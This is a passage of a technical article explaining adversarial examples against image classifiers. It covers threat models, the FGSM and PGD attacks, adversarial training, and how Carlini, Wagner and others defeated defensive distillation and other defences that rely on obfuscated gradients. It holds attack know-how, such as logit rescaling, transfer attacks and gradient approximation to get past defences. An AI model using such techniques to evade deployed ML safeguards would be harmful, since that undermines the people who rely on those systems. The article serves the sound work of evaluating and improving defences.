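# Why adversarial training and defensive distillation protect against specific attacks and cost clean accuracy

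## Adversarial examples, the two defences and how they are measured

Adversarial training and defensive distillation are two ways of training a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its answer. Both grew out of work on classifiers, models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 researchers found that image classifiers with excellent test scores could misclassify pictures that looked unaltered to a person. Such pictures are called adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies these attacks as evasion because the attacker alters only the input to the trained model. Neither defence addresses poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data.

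### Discovery and explanation

Attacks on spam filters and other simple models are older, but the term "adversarial examples" and the first demonstrations on deep networks come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range:

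$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The search altered photographs of unrelated things so that AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The search succeeded on every sample tried, in every network studied.

These changes do more damage than larger amounts of random noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and a network classified half of them correctly. Adversarial changes more than ten times smaller reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 0%. Other networks also misclassified many of the altered images. A network with 100 units per layer misclassified 20.3% of the examples made against a network with 200, but made no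 errors on images with random noise of a larger average size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for many small changes to an image to add up to a large change in the output. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker changes each of n pixel values by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value (invented weights, but realistic dimensions), the score rises by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. For a fixed ε, the effect of the attack grows with the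 number of pixel values.

The best-known demonstration of adversarial examples used GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to introduce the subject. Adding a faint, noise-like pattern to a picture of a panda produces an image that still looks like the same panda but that the network classifies as a gibbon. The pattern changes each input value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

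### Threat models and norms

The claim that a network resists adversarial examples can be checked only against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows. An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore treat the threat model as part of the defence. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

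*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class, from targeted attacks, which must make it predict a class the attacker chose. The ostrich examples came from targeted attacks, and the gibbon example came from an untargeted one.

The limit on changes usually takes the form of a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm that measures the perturbation δ. Three norms recur in the literature:

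$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

The three budgets allow quite different changes, even when each is set just large enough for all sixteen pixels of a 4 × 4 grey image to change by 0.1 at once. Brightness here runs from 0 for black to 1 for white.

| Norm | What it measures | Budget ε | Largest equal change to all 16 pixels | Largest change to one pixel alone |
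|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the biggest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of all changes | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 (black to white), with 0.6 left over |

All three budgets allow a faint change across the whole image, but only the ℓ1 budget lets an attacker turn one black pixel white. A model might therefore keep its answer under every change the ℓ∞ budget allows and still fail when a single pixel flips, a weakness the ℓ∞ result would not reveal. A value such as "ε = 0.1" also means little without its norm, since under ℓ1 it would limit the sixteen changes to 0.1 in total. The sizes of the same change under different norms differ more on real images. CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Shifting all of them by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 uses up a common ℓ∞ budget.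 When pixels run from 0 to 1, that shift has an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that these norms are a convenience. Someone disguising malware, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. They argue for keeping the convention because a model that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although resisting small changes does not guarantee that it will resist other attacks.

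Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST puts a range of "gray-box" cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are practical because adversarial examples transfer between models, so an attacker can train a substitute network, attack that, and send the results to the real target. Researchers still mostly test defences in the white-box setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this setting permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Carlini and colleagues also argue, drawing on cryptography,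 that designers should not rely on a defence's method staying secret. A defence that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but robustness to black-box attackers does not imply robustness to white-box ones.

### Two gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

Nearly all the evidence on these defences involves attacks that follow a gradient. A classifier learns by reducing a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability for the input x. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

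The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the loss, not by how much, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε. This is provably the most damaging change within an ℓ∞ budget for a linear model, but only an approximation for a deep network. FGSM is designed to be fast, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it does not aim for the smallest change that would work. At ε = 0.25, it still made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

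Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. With S as the set of allowed perturbations and α as the step size, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

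The symbol Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step has left it. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, so the pixel can range from 112 to 128. The attack starts from a random point in that range, say 117. If the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the value rises to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would reach 129, so the projection sets it back to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 in one step, using only the gradient at the original image. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the entire perturbation until its length is ε.

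PGD can still miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They conceded that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

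### Adversarial training and defensive distillation

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into a network's training data, and Goodfellow and colleagues made the idea cheap enough for routine use by generating the examples with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues then gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

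The inner maximisation is the attack. For an image x with label y from the data distribution D, it finds the perturbation in the allowed set S that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights θ that keep the average of those worst losses low. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only the zero perturbation.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, one step of training went roughly as follows.

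1. Draw a batch of labelled images and shift each one to a random starting point within the budget of 8.
2. With the weights frozen, run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image to raise its loss.
3. Feed the altered images to the network and compute the loss against the original, correct labels. A ship with a perturbation on it still counts as a ship.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

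The weights have changed by the next time the same ship comes up, so the old perturbation may no longer work and the attack starts again. This repeated attack distinguishes adversarial training from adding a fixed set of altered images to the data set. It also slows training, because each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations. According to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues, such methods take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

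In principle, the objective protects against more than PGD. If the inner maximum is small for an image, the loss stays small under every perturbation in S, whatever method the attacker uses to find one. But training only approximates that maximum with seven steps of PGD, so the protection is only as good as the approximation. Even a perfect solution would protect only against perturbations in S.

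Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method uses no adversarial examples and instead trains a second network on the softened class probabilities of a first, so that the second network's outputs change less when the input changes slightly. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of the attack they tested fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

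### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated limit. One can rise while the other falls. In the invented example below, an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one classify the same ten photographs before and after an attack.

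| Photographs | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, attacked | Adversarially trained model, clean | Adversarially trained model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 easy ones | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 harder ones | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 borderline ones | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **Accuracy** | **100%** | **0%** | **80%** | **50%** |

The trained model gained 50 points of robust accuracy and lost 20 points of clean accuracy. Which model is better depends on how often anyone attacks it. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. The two borderline photographs that the trained model misclassifies without an attack therefore also count as errors under attack.

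Mądry and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network that reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against PGD with 20 steps. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the adversarially trained network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they ran at ε = 0.3.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model. The same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. It scored 64.2% against a black-box attack that used seven-step PGD examples transferred from an independently trained copy. Its true robust accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, cannot exceed the lowest of these numbers and may be well below it. Carlini and colleagues therefore give little weight to tests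 with off-the-shelf attacks and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking, and testing with a standard attack will then overstate the model's robustness.

### Three claims, and what could settle them

Three general claims about adversarial training and defensive distillation call for testing:

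1. Each defence holds mainly against the attacks that its designers had in mind.
2. Each lowers clean accuracy.
3. Neither fits anomaly detectors well, that is, models that usually learn from normal data alone and flag whatever looks unusual.

None of these claims is obvious. Mądry and colleagues hoped for the opposite of the first, that training against PGD would protect against every gradient attack. Vassilev's presentation for NIST supports the second, listing accuracy and adversarial robustness among the attributes that no AI system can maximise together. Yet Papernot and colleagues made preserving accuracy a design requirement for defences, and in early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

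The first claim, that the defences protect against specific attacks, also has two readings. Suppose a defence is meant to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. It may stop some attacks within that limit but not others, in which case it is broken. It may also fail against other kinds of change. Under the rule that Carlini and colleagues set out, this second failure doesn't break the defence, because those changes were outside its stated scope, though it may show that the scope was too narrow to be of much use. The first failure is more serious.

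Attack studies are better at disproving claims of robustness than at explaining why a defence works. One attack that succeeds within the stated threat model disproves a claim, but however many attacks fail, a better one may exist. To study causes, researchers train the same network on the same data with and without a defence and compare the results. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM-based training cut the error on adversarial MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. To check whether any disturbance of the images would have worked as well, they also trained with random noise of the same size. The error stayed at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the gain came from the adversarial direction of the changes. Such a result holds for the data, network and budget of the experiment, and the clean accuracy figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show how much can depend on those.

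A proof can cover every possible attack, which no experiment can, but only under its assumptions. For a linear model, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε provably shifts the score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Deep networks seldom satisfy such simple assumptions, and NIST observes that protections in this field tend to be empirical, adopted because they appear to work. Comparisons across many published models are broader than single experiments and can show whether a pattern holds across research groups. However, the models differ in size, training data and budget all at once, so a correlation between robust and clean accuracy across fifty models is not enough to establish what adversarial training did to any one of them.

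## How attacks defeated defensive distillation

Defensive distillation leaves a classifier's architecture alone and changes how its last layer, the softmax, behaves during training. The softmax receives one raw score per class, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Papernot and colleagues used a version with an extra setting, the temperature T, which divides every logit z before the conversion:

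$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Ordinary classifiers use T = 1, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. Suppose a network has two classes, "7" and "1", and gives a handwritten 7 the logits 4 and 2. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and at T = 20 they are 0.52 and 0.48. The class "7" remains more probable at every temperature, because dividing both logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

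Hinton and colleagues had devised distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for defence:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run the teacher over the training images at that temperature and record all its probabilities for each image. These are the soft labels.
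3. Train a second network, the student, on the same images with the soft labels in place of the ordinary ones, again at T = 20.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student to classify new images.

An ordinary label marks a badly written 7 as a 7 and nothing else, whereas a soft label might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". Papernot and colleagues argued that the extra information stops the student from becoming overconfident about single training images and so makes its output change more smoothly around them. They also worked out how strongly each probability reacts to each input value:

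$$\nabla_x F_i=\frac{1}{T}\,F_i\Big(\nabla_x z_i-\sum_l F_l\,\nabla_x z_l\Big)$$

If the logits stay fixed, a higher T makes these derivatives smaller. The student runs at T = 1, so the factor 1/T no longer reduces them. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the weights had stored the lower sensitivity, but said this step of the argument needed further formal analysis.

### The original tests

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer network for each. They used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which they had helped develop. JSMA estimates how each input value affects each class, picks the values that best raise a chosen wrong class relative to the others, and pushes them to a fixed extreme. It repeats this until the network outputs the wrong class or more than 112 values have changed. This limit applies to the number of values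 changed, regardless of how much each one changes, a measure known as ℓ0. For each data set, they took 100 test images and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 2 | 82.23% | 87.67% |
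| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 1 barely helped on MNIST and did not help on CIFAR-10. A student trained at T = 1 also learns from a teacher's probabilities, so the protection came from the high temperature.

Defensive distillation also raised the average share of pixels that JSMA had to change on MNIST, from 1.55% to about 14%. The new average is close to the attack's limit of 112 of an image's 784 pixels (14.3%), which suggests that most runs had simply reached that limit. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with FGSM at ε = 0.3 on MNIST. The attack's success rate fell from 88.03% on an ordinary network to below 1.5% on a network distilled at T = 100.

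Defensive distillation changed clean accuracy only slightly. At temperature T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% for the MNIST network and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% for the CIFAR-10 network. Papernot and colleagues reported that, across the full range of temperatures, the MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points, while the CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37 and gained accuracy at some temperatures.

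These figures, from two sets of images, give only weak support to the claim that distillation lowers clean accuracy. On MNIST, errors rose from 49 to 95 in 10,000 test images. That is more than chance in the choice of test images would explain, though training the same network twice from different starting weights also shifts its accuracy a little. The 0.44-point gain on CIFAR-10 is small enough to be chance. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on MNIST about as much as distillation did (0.4 points), but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 8 points, though with a different network.

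### Why the attacks failed at first

The explanation lies in step 4, the return to T = 1. Suppose a student trained at T = 20 chooses between two classes, and for some image the correct class's logit exceeds the other's by 200. During training, the logits are divided by 20, so the gap shrinks to 10 and the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. At T = 1 the gap is the full 200, and the wrong class gets about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit arithmetic in which such networks usually run cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero.

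With two classes, the formula above reduces to a multiple of F₁F₂. If F₂ is stored as zero, the derivative is zero for every pixel, and so is the loss gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. FGSM uses the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, so it returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point.

Lowering the temperature from 20 to 1 does not move the image further from the network's decision boundary, so any adversarial example that was close to the image at T = 20 is still there at T = 1. An attacker can divide the student's logits by 20 again to recover a usable gradient without changing any prediction.

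The original argument wrongly assumes that the logits stay fixed. Training pushes the probability of the correct class towards its target at any temperature, so when the softmax divides the logits by T, the network learns logits roughly T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016). The sum of the absolute values of the logits for each image averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

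Two results in the 2015 paper fit this account, although Papernot and colleagues read them as signs of a smoother network. Distillation at T = 100 raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Numbers that small are close to the limit of what their software's 32-bit format can hold. They also measured average confidence, counting misclassified images as zero, and got 81.06% at T = 20. The network classified 81.39% of the images correctly, so its average confidence in those must have been about 99.6%, as one would expect from a saturated softmax.

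### The attacks by Carlini and Wagner

Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation with two small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by T before taking derivatives of the softmax probabilities, which keeps the gradients from vanishing. They also ranked pixels by a simpler rule, which let them search single pixels instead of pairs. Against a network distilled at T = 100, a setting at which the original JSMA had a success rate of 0.45%, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. It also worked at the other temperatures from 1 to 100.

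The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels on average. This doesn't show that distillation made networks more vulnerable, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks, and they noted that the comparison was not entirely fair.

It was at first unclear which version of JSMA the original test had used. JSMA as first published takes derivatives of the logits, so rounding in the softmax cannot hurt it. Carlini and Wagner therefore first attributed its failure to the equal weight it gives to a change in any logit, including those of classes with no chance of winning. If changing a pixel would raise the target class by 10 but also raise the least likely class by 15, the attack does not select it, although the second increase has practically no effect on the probabilities. Larger logits make this weakness worse. Papernot and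 colleagues then told them privately that they had used the softmax outputs against distilled networks, which agrees with the description in the 2015 paper. In their next paper, Carlini and Wagner analysed both versions. Both fail on distilled networks, the softmax version because its gradients vanish and the logit version because it weighs irrelevant classes too heavily. Which version was used therefore affects the explanation for the original attack's failure, but not whether distillation works.

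That next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced JSMA altogether. For an image x and a target class t, it searches for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where Z stands for the logits. With κ = 0, f measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. The constant c sets how much weight the search puts on fooling the network as against keeping the change small. The attack tries different values of c and keeps the smallest one that works. To keep every pixel between black and white, the ℓ2 version writes each pixel as a function (a rescaled hyperbolic tangent) that cannot leave that range.

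Distillation does little to hinder this search. If training makes every logit 100 times larger, f also becomes 100 times larger, and dividing c by 100 gives exactly the same problem. Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates on an ordinary MNIST network. Three of the candidates that used softmax probabilities failed on between 26% and 56% of attempts with random targets, so a saturated softmax could make attacks fail even on an undefended network.

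Carlini and Wagner built ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of their attack and ran them on ordinary networks and on networks distilled at T = 100. Every version succeeded on 100% of the images on both kinds of network. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and randomly chosen target classes, the average size of the change was as follows:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
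|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That seems fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, distillation gave some protection, since the attacker needed roughly 80% more distortion under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. But the average ℓ∞ distortion was still only 0.023, or about six brightness levels out of 255, which is below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8.

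Better attacks also broke defensive distillation within the perturbation limits for which its designers had reported protection. The designers' JSMA test allowed 112 changed values, but the new attack needed only 19 on MNIST. Their FGSM test used ε = 0.3, but the new ℓ∞ attack needed only 0.18.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA's success again fell steeply as the temperature rose. With their ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

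Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM work again too, but distillation still resisted it, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. The rounding argument therefore does not fully account for FGSM's failure, though the failure of such a crude attack is poor evidence of robustness. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that much simpler attacks than Carlini and Wagner's, including one called TGSM, also defeat distillation.

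### Gradient masking and transfer

Distillation is thus a case of gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and others. Masking does not stop adversarial examples from transferring between models. In that paper, examples computed on an undefended substitute also fooled the distilled network, although direct attacks on it had failed.

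Carlini and Wagner used transfer as a general test for defences. A positive κ in their objective makes the search continue until the target class leads by a margin of κ in the logits, so the first network misclassifies the result with high confidence. They expected such examples to transfer better. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, transfer rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a distilled network was harder and required a larger margin, but it still reached 100% at κ = 40.

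*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states as a general rule that an attacker can use transfer to evade any defence that interferes with the search for adversarial examples but leaves the model's wrong predictions in place. Other attacks, such as the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), need neither a gradient nor a substitute model. The Boundary Attack uses only the model's final predicted class, so masking the gradient does not block it. It broke distilled networks in tests where FGSM failed.

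### The extended version

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted both criticisms. They wrote that distillation destroyed the gradients attacks rely on without reducing the model's error, and that adversarial examples made for an undefended model also fooled the distilled one. Their new version uses T = 1 throughout instead of a high temperature, which removes the cause of the rounding problem.

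The soft labels now express uncertainty in another way. After ordinary training, the first network processes each training image 20 times with dropout switched on, meaning that it ignores a random selection of its units on each pass. If the logits vary a lot between passes, the network is uncertain about that image. Call this variance σ. The second network has one additional output, an outlier class, and its training labels are

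$$k_{\text{correct}}=1-\alpha\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}},\qquad k_{\text{outlier}}=\alpha\frac{\sigma(x)}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

with every other class at zero. Papernot and McDaniel set α to 0.9. An image with half the maximum uncertainty then gets 0.55 for its correct class and 0.45 for "outlier". An extra term in the loss pushes the correct logit above the other real classes, to deal with very small perturbations. At test time, the defence succeeds if the network either recovers the correct class of an altered image or files it under "outlier".

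They tested the new network on MNIST against a version of FGSM, JSMA and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner. An undefended network misclassified 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the resulting images. The new network handled a large share of the first two kinds correctly when the ℓ2 norm of the change was below 4. The optimisation attack could still evade it when the attack's confidence parameter κ was between 2 and 2.5, a range they called an evasion window. They also transferred attacks from defended and undefended substitutes, and got error rates similar to those of direct attacks. This matters because a model that masks its gradients typically does worse against transferred examples than against direct ones.

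With the repair, clean accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the same network without the defence, so errors rose from 159 to 272 in 10,000. This loss is larger than the original method's on MNIST at T = 20, and is better evidence that distillation can reduce accuracy. The size of the loss depends on α, and at values of 1.0 and above the network rejects more and more normal digits as outliers.

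It is harder to judge how much robustness the extended version adds. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary and tested only on MNIST. They ran the kind of attack that had defeated the first version and checked for masking, neither of which the 2015 paper did. But the evidence for added robustness still comes from attacks that the designers chose and ran themselves, as did the 0.45% figure.

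### Obfuscated gradients

Defensive distillation was an early case of a common mistake, which is to treat gradient masking as robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers had claimed white-box robustness based on experiments, without a proof. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each within the threat model its designers had set.

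Defences obscured the gradient in several ways, and each had to be attacked differently. Some added a preprocessing step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value with a row of bits that show which levels it exceeds, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no bits. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, this attack reduced accuracy for the encoding alone to 0%, from the 50% its designers had measured under attack.

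Other defences used randomness. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings and reduced accuracy to 0%. A third group of defences ran the image through a long internal computation in which gradients shrank to nothing or grew without limit. Athalye and colleagues either approximated that computation or rewrote the problem to avoid it. Distillation was not among the nine defences they examined, but it would fit their first category, which includes gradients lost to numerical instability.

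They also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspicious:

- one-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Defensive distillation had the second symptom, since adversarial examples made on a substitute model fooled the distilled network when direct attacks had found none. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had it too. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%.

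Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the usual budget of 8/255, it kept 47% accuracy. This was close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured, so their claim stood. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the original evaluation had checked for all five symptoms of obfuscated gradients.

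The other defence that survived was cascade adversarial training, which trains on some examples computed against an earlier model and uses single-step attacks for the rest. Athalye and colleagues could not lower its reported accuracy either, but that was only 16% at ε = 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70%. If an attack study cannot lower a defence's reported accuracy, the designers measured it honestly, but the defence may still be weak.

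A weak attack in the training loop can undermine adversarial training. Thermometer encoding was combined with adversarial training, but the attack used to generate the training examples could not get past the encoding properly. Against a stronger attack, the combined model kept 30% accuracy, well below adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, although a test with the training attack had shown an improvement.

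### What a surviving defence has shown

An attack study can show that a defence fails but not that it works, so the 47% accuracy that adversarial training kept is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Such a bound can be far too high. On MNIST, JSMA's success rate against defensive distillation rose from 0.45% to 96.4% after a few changes to the attack. Papernot and colleagues had considered such an attack but judged it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence, because they reasoned that existing attacks were approximately optimal against any model. Carlini and Wagner replied that JSMA was never claimed to be optimal, and they asked designers to find out why an attack fails before counting the failure as evidence for their defence.

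The case for adversarial training is stronger than the case for distillation was. Researchers who had broken seven other defences attacked it knowing how it worked and found its gradients usable. This rules out the fault that made distillation fail, though a better attack within the same budget may still exist. Athalye and colleagues recommended counting an image as safe only if it withstands every attack tried on it, because averaging the results of each attack separately hides cases where different attacks succeed on different images.

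Their result also applies only to the threat model they tested. They did not refute the claim by Mądry and colleagues of robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, but they warned that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness against changes measured by another norm.

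## Training on one attack and testing on others

An attack not used in training can defeat a network in three ways. It may search more thoroughly within the same threat model, make larger changes to the image, or make a different kind of change, such as a rotation. Only the more thorough search breaks the defence within its stated scope. Researchers use the term "overfitting" to the training attack for more than one of these cases, although the causes and remedies differ.

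### Networks trained on single-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The figures are accuracies.

| Training attack | No attack | FGSM | Small random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
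| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM resisted nearly every FGSM example but no PGD examples. Both attacks used the same perturbation budget, so this failure is within the threat model. The network was also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones.

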